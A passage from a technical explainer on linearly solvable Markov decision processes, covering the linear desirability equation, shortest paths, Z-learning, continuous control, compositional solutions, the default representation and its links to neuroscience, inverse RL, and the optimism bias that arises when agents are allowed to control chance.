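For a larger problem, put the passive transition probabilities among non-terminal states in a matrix P_NN, and those from non-terminal to terminal states in a matrix P_NT. Let R be the diagonal matrix with exp(−r(s)/β) for each non-terminal state. The equations become

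(R − P_NN) z_N = P_NT z_T

where z_T holds the known desirabilities of the terminal states and z_N the unknown ones. In the two-state example this is

(e − ½) z₁ − ½ z₂ = 0

−½ z₁ + e z₂ = ½

A computer can solve a system like this directly, and then it has the optimal policy. Policy iteration has to solve a similar system for every policy it tries. In lecture slides on ordinary MDPs, Todorov (2014) writes the evaluation step for a fixed policy as

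(I − P_NN) V_N = r_N + P_NT r_T

with the policy's own transition probabilities in the matrices. It has one unknown per non-terminal state, like the LMDP's system, but its solution is the value of one policy, which may be a poor one. The 2009 paper therefore puts the cost of solving an entire LMDP at half a step of policy iteration.

Todorov tested this on a simulated car that has to drive over a hill and park, with its position and speed divided into a grid of 101 by 101 states. He approximated the continuous problem both as an ordinary MDP with 101 possible accelerations and as an LMDP, and the two led to equally good driving. Solving the MDP by policy iteration took ten linear solves, while the LMDP took one. Policy iteration also spent time searching for the best acceleration in each state.

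Most large problems require an iterative method instead of a direct solution. The obvious one starts with every z equal to 1, puts the current values into the right-hand side of the linear equation, takes the results as the new values, and repeats. In the two-state example, seven rounds give both desirabilities correct to three decimal places.

This iteration converges because repeated rounds shrink the error in the current values. Each round multiplies the error by the passive transition probabilities among non-terminal states and by exp(r/β). If the system can reach a terminal state from anywhere, some probability eventually leaves the non-terminal states, so the first factor shrinks the error in the long run. The second shrinks it further when rewards are negative. In the example, the two together leave about 30% of the error after each round. In Todorov's simulations on randomly generated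 problems, the number of rounds did not systematically depend on the number of states. But each round carries information about the goal back by only one transition, so a state 50 steps away needs at least 50 rounds before its value is meaningful.

The method can fail when rewards are positive. Esterhuysen and Jonsson require the reward to be negative in every non-terminal state, which is stricter than necessary. In the two-state example, the iteration converges as long as the reward per step is below about 0.21. Avoiding the goal forever incurs an average penalty of at least 0.21 nats per step, so if the reward is above that level, the agent can accumulate unlimited net reward by never reaching the goal, and the value is infinite.

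Removing the maximum also makes the computation easier to run on encrypted data. In *Efficient Implementation of Reinforcement Learning over Homomorphic Encryption*, Suh and Tanaka (2025) consider a client who wants a cloud server to compute a policy without revealing the problem to it. Fully homomorphic encryption lets the server add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, but comparing them is difficult. Ordinary value iteration compares actions in every round, so the client may have to keep decrypting intermediate results. The linear iteration uses only additions and multiplications. Suh and Tanaka ran a learning version of it on encrypted data in a small simulated grid world, where it converged with an acceptable error.

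### Horizons, averages and discounting

So far the agent has maximised its total reward until it reaches a terminal state. Todorov gives the corresponding equation for each of the other usual objectives. Written for rewards and a general β, they are:

| Objective | Equation for the desirability | Linear in z? |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward until a terminal state | z(s) = exp(r(s)/β) Σ p(s′\|s) z(s′) | Yes |
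| Total reward over a fixed number of steps | z_t(s) = exp(r(s)/β) Σ p(s′\|s) z_{t+1}(s′) | Yes |
| Average reward per step, c | exp(c/β) z(s) = exp(r(s)/β) Σ p(s′\|s) z(s′) | Yes, as an eigenvalue problem |
| Discounted total reward | z(s) = exp(r(s)/β) Σ p(s′\|s) z(s′)^γ | No |

With a fixed number of steps, the desirability depends on the time as well as the state. The computation starts from the final rewards and works backwards, multiplying by the same matrix at each step, or by a different one if the rewards or passive dynamics change over time. Ordinary MDPs with a fixed number of steps also don't require solving simultaneous equations, so the penalty saves only the search over actions.

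When a task never ends, the total reward is usually infinite, so the agent can maximise its average reward per step instead. V then measures how much better or worse it is to start in one state rather than another. The unknown average c appears in the equation as a factor exp(c/β), which makes this an eigenvalue problem. The solution is a vector of desirabilities that the matrix rescales without changing its direction. A matrix usually has several such eigenvectors, but desirabilities must be positive, and only the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue has all positive entries. If that eigenvalue is λ, the best average reward is β log λ.

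Suppose the agent tosses the coin forever. Call the two states heads and tails, with a reward of −1 for being in heads and 0 for tails, and let the passive dynamics choose either state with probability 1/2. At β = 1, the row of the matrix for tails is 0.5 and 0.5, and the row for heads is 0.184 and 0.184. The largest eigenvalue is 0.684, so the best average is ln 0.684 = −0.38 per toss. This equals the value of the single toss because one toss has no effect on the next.

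*Fast rates for online learning in Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (2017) assumes for this case that the passive dynamics can reach any state from any other and don't run in a fixed cycle. Under these conditions a stationary policy, one that doesn't change over time, is optimal. *Online Markov decision processes with Kullback-Leibler control cost* (2014) gives the equation its older name, the multiplicative Poisson equation. Todorov shows that multiplying the principal eigenvectors of the matrix and its transpose state by state, then rescaling, gives the fraction of time the controlled agent spends in each state. For the coin, the fraction for heads is 27%.

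Discounting is the exception. A discount factor γ slightly below 1 makes each later reward count for less, and it is the most common choice in reinforcement learning. The agent now values a next state at γV(s′), while the penalty for the current step stays at full weight. The maximum still disappears by the same argument, and what remains is

V(s) = r(s) + β log Σ_s′ p(s′|s) exp(γV(s′)/β)

The exponential on the right is z(s′)^γ. In a linear equation, doubling the desirability of every next state would double the desirability of the current one. With γ = 0.9, the current state's desirability is multiplied by only 1.87. Redefining the desirability as exp(γV/β) makes the right-hand side linear but gives the left-hand side the exponent 1/γ, so the equation is still nonlinear.

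Adding a chance of ending to the passive dynamics keeps the equation linear, but it doesn't reproduce discounting. In an ordinary MDP, discounting by 0.9 is equivalent to a 10% chance that the task ends after each step. In an LMDP, the agent can change that chance by incurring a penalty. Suppose it has one state with a reward of −1 per step and nothing to do but wait. The state's discounted value is −10. If ending is just another transition, then at β = 1 the agent raises the chance of ending from 10% to 67%, and the value is −2.90. If we forbid the agent to change this chance, the exponent γ returns and the equation is no longer linear.

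Dvijotham and Todorov leave discounted problems out of their survey for this reason, and *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the absence of discounting as standard for LMDPs. With discounting, the optimal transitions still have an exact formula, and Todorov found that the iteration still converges quickly. But everything that depends on linearity is lost, including the single linear solve.

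### Shortest paths

The table for the two-state example ends with values of −2 and −1, which are minus the number of steps to the goal. The same happens on any graph, which gives a rather roundabout way of finding shortest paths. Let the passive dynamics be a random walk that takes each link out of a node with equal probability. Keep β at 1, give each step before the destination a reward of −ρ, and make ρ large. (Only the ratio of ρ to β matters, so this has the same effect as making β small.)

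Todorov's limit argument depends on the penalty being bounded. If no node has more than d links, always taking a particular link costs at most ln d nats. Now suppose the shortest path from some node has s steps. An agent that follows it exactly loses ρs in reward and at most s ln d in penalties. No agent can arrive in fewer than s steps, and penalties are never negative. The value V of the node therefore satisfies

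s ≤ −V/ρ ≤ s + (s ln d)/ρ

As ρ grows, the last term vanishes and −V/ρ approaches s, the length of the shortest path. Since s is a whole number, rounding −V/ρ down gives exactly s once ρ exceeds s ln d.

For smaller ρ, the value also reflects how many good routes there are. Todorov gives the example of a small graph in which every way out of one node is equally good. The agent follows the random walk unchanged there, so the penalty is zero. At another node it has to force a particular turn, and the penalty is 0.6. Of two nodes at the same distance from the destination, the one that leaves more room for error has the higher value.

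Network researchers arrived at the same quantity while working on a different problem. *Developments in the theory of randomized shortest paths* (2012) sums it over both directions of travel to measure the distance between two nodes. The distance becomes the ordinary shortest-path distance as the penalty vanishes, and one based on a random walk's round-trip time when the penalty dominates.

Todorov tried the method on a 2003 map of internet routers with 190,914 nodes and 609,066 links. He optimised both programs equally, and with ρ set to 40, the linear method was about five times faster than a version of dynamic programming adapted to the problem. The true path lengths ranged from 1 to 15. Every approximate length was too high by less than 1, so rounding down gave the exact lengths.

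The comparison doesn't establish that this is a good way to find shortest paths. In the 2009 paper, Todorov acknowledged that he had not yet compared the method thoroughly with dedicated algorithms, though he suspected that they would be less efficient. They seem unlikely to be less efficient on a graph like this one, where every link counts the same. Breadth-first search, which works outward from the destination one layer at a time, finds the exact lengths while looking at each link at most twice. The linear iteration looks at every link in every round, and it needs at least 15 rounds to reach the most distant routers. If links have different lengths, breadth-first search no longer works, but the linear equation needs only a small change. If the agent's moves are deterministic, each move can have its own reward, as in Suh and Tanaka's version, and the factor exp(r/β) goes inside the sum.

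Numerical precision is the more serious limit. Desirability shrinks by a factor of at least exp(ρ) with every step from the destination. At ρ = 40 and a distance of 15 steps, z is below e⁻⁶⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶¹. The smallest positive double-precision number is about e⁻⁷⁴⁴, so at ρ = 50 the same router's desirability would become exactly zero, and its distance could not be recovered. Todorov solved the router problem 500 times, with randomly chosen destinations, for each of ten values of ρ between 25 and 70. Low values overestimated some path lengths by one step and high values turned some desirabilities into zeros, but neither happened over a comfortable range in between.

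That range narrows as paths get longer, because ρ must exceed s ln d while ρs must stay below about 744. The routers have 6.4 links each on average. If every router had exactly that many and only one shortest path led to the destination, both conditions could hold only for paths of up to about 19 steps, far fewer than a road network or a large maze would require.

The usual remedy for such tiny numbers is to work with their logarithms. *A Constrained Randomized Shortest-Paths Framework for Optimal Exploration* gives the equation in this form. It is the recurrence of the Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for shortest paths, with the minimum replaced by a soft minimum:

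cost(s) = −β log Σ_s′ p(s′|s) exp( −[ step cost + cost(s′) ] / β )

Here cost(s) is −V(s). A program can subtract the smallest bracketed cost before taking exponentials and add it back afterwards, so that at least one term is always of reasonable size. This prevents the underflow but makes the equation nonlinear again, so the program has to iterate instead of calling a linear solver.

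## What the linear equation makes possible

The linear equation gives the value of a state using only an average over what the default policy does, which can be estimated from samples. Because the equation is linear, a weighted sum of its solutions is also a solution. Most uses of LMDPs depend on one of these two facts.

### Estimating values from random behaviour

The linear equation gives z(s) as exp(r(s)/β) times the average of z over the next states. If we replace each z on the right with its own equation, and continue until every path reaches a terminal state, we get

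z(s) = E_0[ exp(R/β) ]

Here R is the total reward along a path, including the terminal reward, and E_0 is the average over paths that start at s and follow the default policy. To estimate z(s), we can run the default policy from s many times and average exp(R/β), without optimising anything or calculating a penalty. In the example with two states and a goal, half the runs from state 2 reach the goal in one step and each contribute e⁻¹, or 0.368. The others each contribute at most 0.050, and the average is 0.192, as before.

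The number of runs required depends on β. The average square of exp(R/β) is the average of exp(2R/β), which is the desirability the same state would have if β were half as large. The variance of a single run, relative to the square of the mean, is therefore

z(s; β/2) / z(s; β)² − 1

For state 1, the relative variance is 0.30 at β = 5, 1.64 at β = 1 and 2.93 at β = 0.25, so a standard error of 10% takes about 30, 164 and 293 runs. The relative variance approaches 3 as β shrinks further, because only the fastest path then contributes noticeably, and the default policy takes that path from state 1 a quarter of the time. In general, if the default policy takes a best path with probability q, the relative variance approaches 1/q − 1 as β shrinks. In a maze with 20 two-way junctions and a single best route, q is about one in a million, so the same accuracy takes about 100 million runs. With far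 fewer runs, the best route will probably never come up and the estimate will be much too low.

Importance sampling reduces this problem. We draw paths from a better policy and multiply each path's contribution by its probability under the default divided by its probability under the policy we used. The ideal choice is the optimal policy, which takes a path with probability

p*(path) = p_0(path) exp(R/β) / z(s)

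The optimal policy is the tilted policy applied to whole paths. If we sample paths from it and correct for the change from the passive dynamics, every path contributes exactly z(s), so one run would be enough. The optimal policy isn't known in advance, so Dvijotham and Todorov sample from the policy implied by their latest estimate of z, and find that this speeds up convergence substantially. The correction requires knowing the probabilities of the passive dynamics, which plain sampling does not require.

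The same formula implies that the most likely path of the optimally controlled system from s is the one that maximises R + β log p_0(path), because z(s) is the same for every path from s. Todorov points out that finding this path is a deterministic planning problem, for which efficient methods exist even when the system has too many dimensions for a grid of states.

### Learning from default behaviour

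Z-learning, which Todorov introduced, updates its estimate of z after every step instead of waiting for a path to end. When the default policy moves from s to s′, the update is

ẑ(s) ← (1 − η) ẑ(s) + η exp(r(s)/β) ẑ(s′)

where the learning rate η shrinks over time. The last factor, exp(r(s)/β) ẑ(s′), averages out to the right-hand side of the linear equation, so the estimates stop drifting only when they satisfy it.

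In Z-learning, the agent follows the default policy throughout but learns the values of the optimal one. Temporal-difference learning has a similar update but learns the value of the policy that generates the steps, so the agent then has to improve that policy and learn its value again. Q-learning can also learn optimal values while the agent follows another policy, but it stores a value for every action in every state and takes a maximum over actions at each update. Z-learning stores one value per state and doesn't need to take a maximum, because that step was already done in deriving the linear equation.

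Todorov compared Z-learning with Q-learning on a grid with obstacles, where the agent could stay put or move to any of up to eight neighbouring squares. Every step before the goal had a reward of −1. Q-learning requires ordinary actions, so he built an MDP with such actions and the same optimal values. He tuned both learning rates by hand. Over ten runs, Z-learning approached the optimal values faster and produced better policies. This is not very surprising, since Q-learning had up to nine values to learn in each square and the problem was already an LMDP. Both methods did better when they acted on what they had learned so far than when they moved at random. Z-learning again needs importance weights to learn while acting this way, and computing them requires a model of the passive dynamics.

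Z-learning assumes a task that ends. *KL-Learning* (Bierkens and Kappen, 2011) extends it to tasks that never end, in which the agent maximises its average reward. The equation then contains an unknown eigenvalue, which the algorithm estimates alongside z by keeping the estimate equal to the sum of all the desirabilities. Each step takes a few arithmetic operations, however many states there are, and the agent never has to return to a starting state. In the paper's numerical example, the algorithm converged about as fast as Z-learning and the power method, which repeatedly multiplies by the full matrix.

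### Continuous time

Cars and robot arms move continuously and with some noise. A simple model with one variable x is

dx = a(x) dt + u dt + σ dω

where a(x) is the drift when nobody steers, u is the control and σ dω is random noise of size σ. After a short time h, the new position has a normal distribution with variance σ²h. The control shifts the mean of this distribution by uh and leaves the variance alone. For two normal distributions with equal variance, the KL divergence is the squared distance between the means divided by twice the variance:

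KL = (uh)² / (2σ²h) = u²h / (2σ²)

A penalty on the square of the control, the usual way to charge for effort in engineering, is therefore a KL penalty. (It also ties the price of control to the noise, which restricts the problems it fits.)

The continuous version of the Bellman equation is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation. With the best u already inserted, it reads

0 = r + a V′ + (σ²/2) V″ + (σ²/2β) (V′)²

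where primes denote derivatives with respect to x. The squared term comes from the maximum over u and makes the equation nonlinear. Now substitute V = β log z. The second derivative V″ becomes β z″/z − β (z′/z)², and its second part exactly cancels the squared term. What remains is linear:

a z′ + (σ²/2) z″ = −(r/β) z

The best control is u = σ² z′/z, a push toward more desirable positions.

Suppose a particle with no drift loses 1 unit of reward per unit of time until it reaches zero, and let σ and β be 1. From a starting position x above zero, the solution is z = exp(−√2 x). The value is −√2 x, and the best control is a steady push toward zero at speed √2. Half of the expected loss comes from the time taken and half from the control effort. Without control, the particle would eventually reach zero, but the average time would be infinite.

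Fleming and Mitter used this transformation in 1982 to show that estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements corresponds to a control problem with a linear equation. Kappen noticed in 2005 that the solution is also an average over random paths, so sampling can approximate it. According to Todorov, this was the first use of such sampling for continuous control problems.

A grid works too when there are only a few variables. In the example of the car on a hill, Todorov found that repeatedly applying the linear equation was about 10 times faster than policy iteration and 100 times faster than value iteration, which repeatedly applies the ordinary Bellman equation.

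### Adding solutions together

Suppose several tasks have the same passive dynamics and the same rewards along the way, and differ only in their terminal rewards. If the exponentiated terminal rewards of a new task are a weighted sum of those of the old tasks,

exp(r_new/β) = Σ_i w_i exp(r_i/β) at every terminal state,

then z_new = Σ_i w_i z_i at every other state too.

Take a corridor of three squares with exit A at the left end and exit B at the right. The default policy steps left or right with equal probability, each step has a reward of −1 and β is 1. First solve the task in which A has a reward of 0 and B is forbidden, so that z is 1 at A and 0 at B. Then solve the reverse. Now open both exits and give B a reward of 1, leaving A at 0. The exponentiated rewards are 1 and e, and these are the weights:

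| Square | z with only A open | z with only B open | z with both open (A + 2.718 × B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.191 | 0.007 | 0.209 |
| Middle | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.135 |
| Right | 0.007 | 0.191 | 0.525 |

The last column gives the exact solution of the new task. From the middle square, the agent steps right with probability 0.525/(0.209 + 0.525) = 0.72 and eventually leaves through B 73% of the time. From the left square, it leaves through A 91% of the time, because B's extra reward doesn't make up for two more steps. The new policy is a mixture of the two single-exit policies, in shares that vary from square to square. In the left square, the policy for B has a share of 2.718 × 0.007/0.209, or about 9%.

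When β is small, the largest term dominates the sum, and the value of the combined task approaches that of the better single task. The combined task always means reaching one exit or the other, so no choice of weights produces an agent that visits both. For a series of goals, Piray and Daw suggest treating each goal as a separate episode that starts where the last one ended.

Composition also extends a standard method in control engineering, in which engineers directly write down the solution for a system with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic rewards. The desirability function for such a system is Gaussian. Todorov adds these functions together to solve problems whose final reward is the log of any mixture of Gaussians, such as one with a peak at each of several targets. For tasks that never end, composition isn't guaranteed to be optimal, but Dvijotham and Todorov report that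 it can still give good approximations in difficult animation problems.

### Solving for every goal in advance

Piray and Daw take the linear system for the non-terminal states and invert its matrix once. They call the result the default representation:

M = ( diag(exp(−r_N/β)) − P_NN )⁻¹

(They write λ for β.) Here r_N contains the rewards of the non-terminal states. The desirabilities are then

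z_N = M P_NT exp(r_T/β)

When the terminal rewards r_T change, M stays the same, so the agent finds its new optimal values by multiplying a stored matrix by a new vector, with no further planning.

*Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* shows that the entry of M for two states s and s′ is a sum over all paths from s to s′, with each path weighted by its probability under the default policy and by the exponential of its reward divided by β. The older successor representation counts how often an agent will visit each state under a particular policy. It gives that policy's value for any set of rewards, including rewards along the way, but it doesn't give the best policy. The default representation, M, gives optimal values for the penalised problem after rewards change, but only if the changes are confined to terminal rewards.

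Other changes alter the matrix. If a new wall affects only a few states, Piray and Daw correct M with a standard formula for updating an inverse, which takes much less computation than inverting the matrix again. They use the same formula to turn an ordinary state into a new goal.

Esterhuysen and Jonsson instead store the product M P_NT, which they call the terminal representation. In the corridor, it consists of the columns for exits A and B in the table above. For a problem with 10,000 non-terminal states and four goals, it has 40,000 entries, while M has 100 million. The agent can learn these entries from default behaviour with an update that amounts to Z-learning for every goal at once, and Esterhuysen and Jonsson prove that the update converges. The agent also doesn't need to know the probabilities of stepping into each goal, which it would need if it stored only M. However, someone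 has to specify the possible goals in advance.

### Planning and habit in the brain

Piray and Daw propose that the brain stores something like the default representation. They tested the idea mainly by simulating other researchers' experiments on rats and people.

In one of these experiments, people learned a task with several stages of choices. The experimenters then put a large reward at an end point that people had learned to avoid, and showed them the reward without letting them make the choices that led there. Many people changed their first choice anyway. A successor representation learned during training does not reproduce this change, because it predicts that the agent will keep avoiding that end point. The default representation does reproduce it, even with a default policy that chooses at random. In simulated decision trees with seven levels and random costs, the linear method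 also came close to the lowest possible cost.

The proposal might explain how grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves around, could encode a map for planning that doesn't change with every new goal. In one experiment, rats ran back and forth through a maze of parallel corridors, and the walls changed the rats' grid patterns. When rats learned to run the same route in an open space, the patterns stayed close to those of the open space. This fits a map that depends on where the animal can go under a fixed default policy rather than where it usually goes. The eigenvectors of the default representation are also periodic, like grid patterns, though many lack the hexagonal arrangement of real grid cells. The corrections for new walls resemble the firing of border cells, which respond to nearby boundaries.

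To explain habits, Piray and Daw let the default policy drift slowly toward whatever the agent has been doing. They trained a simulated agent for 1,000 episodes to reach a goal in a building with four rooms. The trained default helped when they moved the goal within the same room. When the goal was in another room, the agent still tended to enter the old room first and did worse than an agent with a random default.

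The same mechanism can produce errors in the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in when the word names another colour. Reading is the more practised response, so naming the ink has a larger penalty and people sometimes read the word by mistake. They make fewer of these errors when they can earn money for correct answers, as the trade-off between reward and penalty predicts. Another simulation reproduces the finding that a signal rats associate with a particular food makes them press the lever for that food, even when they aren't hungry. If the food has no reward, the optimal policy is the default, which the signal has already shifted toward that food.

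These two groups of results support different parts of the theory. As Piray and Daw acknowledge, the habits and errors follow from the penalty alone and would also appear in an agent that never planned. They are therefore weak evidence on whether the brain solves a linear equation. The evidence that it does comes from replanning and grid cells, where the simulations use a fixed, random default. A default that changes with habit would gradually change the map too, so the theory requires a default that is stable in some cases and flexible in others. Piray and Daw suggest that overtraining changes the default only slowly.

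### Later experiments with artificial agents

*Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* applies the default representation to tasks for which researchers had used the successor representation. One is reward shaping, which speeds up learning by adding a small reward for moving in a promising direction. The top eigenvector of the representation, which assigns a number to each state, determines that direction. In the experiments, four small grid worlds gave a reward of −1 for ordinary steps and −20 for some squares, and the shortest route to the goal crossed these low-reward squares. Shaping with the default representation led agents around them and produced higher returns than shaping with the successor representation, which led agents across them. When every step has the same reward, the two representations have the same eigenvectors, so the default representation loses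 this advantage.

The paper also tests transfer between tasks in a building with four goals whose rewards keep changing. A version of the default representation found the optimal policy for each new set of rewards without knowing the transition probabilities. Successor features, the corresponding extension of the successor representation, did worse because they guarantee only a policy at least as good as the ones already learned. Successor features can handle changes to any reward, though, and the paper warns against concluding from this comparison that they work badly in general.

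In exploration problems, the size of a state's row in the representation can serve as a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places. Esterhuysen and Jonsson repeated these tests with the terminal representation. The table gives total returns in thousands, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses:

| Problem and source | No bonus | Successor | Default | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* | 25 (0.8) | 1,206 (566) | 2,964 (252) | – |
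| RiverSwim, Esterhuysen and Jonsson | 23 (0.1) | 98 (25.4) | 2,933 (22.2) | 2,906 (19.3) |
| SixArms, *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* | 265 (157) | 1,066 (2,708) | 3,518 (4,571) | – |
| SixArms, Esterhuysen and Jonsson | 276 (9.4) | 678 (72.1) | 3,127 (214.2) | 2,443 (93.6) |

The results for the default representation are similar in both papers, but the successor representation's return in RiverSwim differs by a factor of 12, so its weakness there may depend heavily on the set-up. The terminal representation nearly matches the default one in RiverSwim and falls clearly behind in SixArms. In reward shaping, Esterhuysen and Jonsson found that these two performed identically, and the terminal representation doesn't require an eigenvector.

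All of these methods keep a table of states, which is impractical when an agent sees images. *DROGO* (Tse and Machado, 2026) trains a neural network to produce the top eigenvector directly. Shaping uses the logarithms of the eigenvector's entries, which can be so close to zero that a small error makes them negative and their logarithms undefined. The network therefore learns the logarithms instead. After training on 200,000 random steps, its output closely matched the exact eigenvector, whether each state was given as a label, coordinates or an image.

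In the four-room world, an agent without shaping took about 14,400 steps to reach the best return, and one using the exact eigenvector of the successor representation took 1,370. An agent using the network's output took about 160 steps if the network had seen coordinates and 1,250 if it had seen images. The average for images is high because the agent learned slowly in a few runs after small errors in the eigenvector. Tse and Machado used only small grid worlds so that they could calculate the exact answer, and we don't yet know how well the network does where that isn't possible.

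### Inferring rewards from behaviour

An observer can also use the formula for the optimal policy to infer differences in soft value from the agent's behavior. In the corridor with both exits open, the agent steps right from the middle square 2.51 times as often as it steps left. The default policy gives both steps equal probability, so the soft value of the right square is ln 2.51, or 0.92, higher than that of the left one.

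Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, estimate all the soft values together by finding those that make the observed moves most likely. This is a convex problem, which means that an optimiser can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. The rewards then follow from the Bellman equation:

r(s) = V(s) − β log Σ_s′ p(s′|s) exp(V(s′)/β)

Earlier methods had to solve the whole control problem again after each new guess at the rewards or the policy. They also faced ambiguity because many reward functions can make the same policy optimal in an ordinary MDP. In an LMDP, the policy determines the reward of every non-terminal state, and the terminal rewards up to a constant.

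Dvijotham and Todorov tested the method on ordinary grid-world MDPs, which they approximated as LMDPs. It was faster than three earlier methods at every grid size. The policy it inferred cost 6% more than the optimal one on the smallest grid and 0.3% more on a larger one. They supplied the exact visit frequency of each state, so these figures don't show how well the method works with limited data. They also proved that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an existing method, implicitly assumes an LMDP with uniform passive dynamics. On the test grids, the maximum-entropy method gave the same answer but took about 20 times as long.

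An observer has to know the passive dynamics to use the method, and can recover rewards only relative to β, because an agent with strong preferences and a large penalty for leaving its default can behave exactly like one with weak preferences and a small penalty.

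## When the equation is not linear

The linear equation rests on one strong assumption. Its solution multiplies each passive transition probability by the desirability of the destination, and the agent has to be able to produce whatever probabilities result. Todorov says so openly: the agent can "reshape the dynamics in any way it wishes". An agent with ordinary actions would need a policy π for which

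Σ_a π(a|s) P(s′|s,a) = p(s′|s) z(s′) / G(s) for every next state s′

Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2012), in *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference*, point out that in general no such policy exists. Bušić and Meyn (2018), in *Action-Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Kullback–Leibler Cost*, illustrate the problem with Todorov's car on a hill. If wind and rain affect the car's transition probabilities, the driver would have to control the weather to reweight those probabilities freely.

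### Penalising actions

In most reinforcement learning, the agent chooses from a given set of actions and pays β KL(π(·|s)||π0(·|s)) for its choice. Chance then picks the next state, and the agent can't influence that. Let Q(s,a) be the value of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

Choosing an action is now the one-step problem with Q as the reward, so its solution is the tilted policy and its value is

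V(s) = β log Σ_a π0(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β)

This is the soft Bellman equation. To see whether it is linear, we can substitute z = exp(V/β):

z(s) = Σ_a π0(a|s) exp(r(s,a)/β) exp( Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) log z(s′) )

The last factor is the geometric mean of z over the possible next states. A linear equation would have the ordinary arithmetic mean there. If each action leads with certainty to one next state, the two means are the same and the equation is linear:

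z(s) = Σ_a π0(a|s) exp(r(s,a)/β) z(next state after a)

Mazes and text generation both fall under this case. *Ground States of Quantum Many Body Lattice Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses an equation of this kind to connect reinforcement learning with the Schrödinger equation. Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, derive such an equation for agents with an entropy bonus, and remark that the literature doesn't seem to mention it explicitly even for that familiar problem.

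The arithmetic mean is at least as large as the geometric mean, so when chance affects the outcome, the linear equation can overstate the value of a state but never understate it.

The nonlinear equation is still fairly easy to solve. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that the version with an entropy bonus and discounting has exactly one solution, and that each round of iteration multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor. Ordinary value iteration has the same guarantee. Agents can also learn the solution from experience, as in *Soft Q(λ)* (2026), which penalises divergence from a default policy.

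The agent can no longer find the values with a single linear solve or add up old solutions to get new ones. Averaging exp(R/β) over runs of the default policy no longer gives the right answer either. Lucky runs dominate that average, so it estimates the overstated value.

### A gamble

Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe action with a reward of 0 and a gamble that gives +2 or −2 with equal probability. The default policy picks each action with probability 1/2, and β is 1. The gamble's expected reward is 0, so Q is 0 for both actions. The agent gains nothing by departing from the default, so it stays at 50/50, and the value is 0.

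To apply the linear equation, we merge the default policy and the coin into one set of passive dynamics, with probabilities of 0.5 for the safe outcome and 0.25 each for winning and losing. Multiplying each probability by its exponentiated reward gives 0.5, 0.25e² = 1.847 and 0.25e⁻² = 0.034, which sum to 2.381. The value is the logarithm of this sum, 0.87.

| Outcome | Passive dynamics | Optimum with an action penalty | Solution of the linear equation |
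|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Win, +2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| Lose, −2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Value | 0 | 0 | 0.87 |

In the linear solution, the agent gambles 79% of the time and wins 98% of its gambles. Its penalty is 0.66 nats. About 0.18 of that comes from gambling more often than the default does, and the other 0.48 comes from changing the coin's odds. A real agent that gambled 79% of the time but couldn't change the odds would have an average reward of 0 and a penalty of 0.18, so its value would be −0.18.

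That mistake is small, but it can become large. Suppose losing gives a reward of −100 instead of −2. With an action penalty, the agent almost never gambles, because Q for the gamble is −49. The linear solution still gambles 79% of the time, because losing already had almost no weight and a larger loss only removes the remainder. A real agent that gambled this often would lose about 39 per decision on average.

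In this example, the penalty on transitions equals the penalty on actions for any agent that has to use a fair coin. If the agent gambles with probability p, its three outcomes have probabilities 1 − p, p/2 and p/2, and their divergence from the passive dynamics equals the divergence of its actions from the default policy. The linear solution therefore differs because it lets the agent control the coin, not because it penalises transitions instead of actions.

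The action and transition penalties differ when several actions have the same effect. Suppose two buttons open a door and the default policy uses both. An agent that always presses the left one incurs an action penalty but no transition penalty, because the door opens just as often as under the default policy.

### Inference and risk

The same optimism appears when researchers treat control as statistical inference. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, sets up the standard version, which gives every step an "optimality" event like the one in Korbak and colleagues' derivation. The agent's policy is the probability of each action given that every step was optimal. With β included, this produces

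Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β log Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) exp(V(s′)/β)

where the soft Bellman equation has the plain average of V(s′). In the example, the gamble's Q becomes ln(½e² + ½e⁻²) = 1.33, and the agent again gambles 79% of the time.

Conditioning on success revises the agent's beliefs about chance as well as about its actions, because if everything went well, the chance events probably went well too. Buying a lottery ticket looks like a good policy for the same reason if we consider only the winners. Levine describes an agent that conditions on success as one that assumes it can control the dynamics, with a penalty for departing from the true ones. His solution is to hold the dynamics at their true probabilities and fit only the policy to the posterior. This restores the plain average over next states, and with it the soft Bellman equation.

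Rawlik and colleagues worked out what happens if we take the inferred policy as the next default and repeat. The policy converges to one that maximises

β log E[exp(R/β)]

where R is the total reward. For modest risks this is roughly the expected reward plus Var(R)/(2β), so variance counts as a benefit, and more so when β is small. In the example, each round multiplies the odds of gambling by 3.76, and after four rounds they are 200 to 1. If the dynamics are held fixed, repeating the update leaves the agent at 50/50. For tasks of fixed length, Rawlik and colleagues prove that this fixed-dynamics version converges to the lowest expected cost.

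*Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning Using Large Deviation Theory* (2021) reaches a similar result using methods from physics. It derives the best long-run behaviour from a single eigenvector, for a wider class of problems than the LMDP. The solution changes only the policy when outcomes are certain, but when they are uncertain it also specifies how the dynamics would have to change.

Ito and Kashima's work places these results in one family, with a parameter for the agent's attitude to risk. Calling it θ, the family is

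Q(s,a) = r(s,a) − (β/θ) log Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) exp(−θV(s′)/β)

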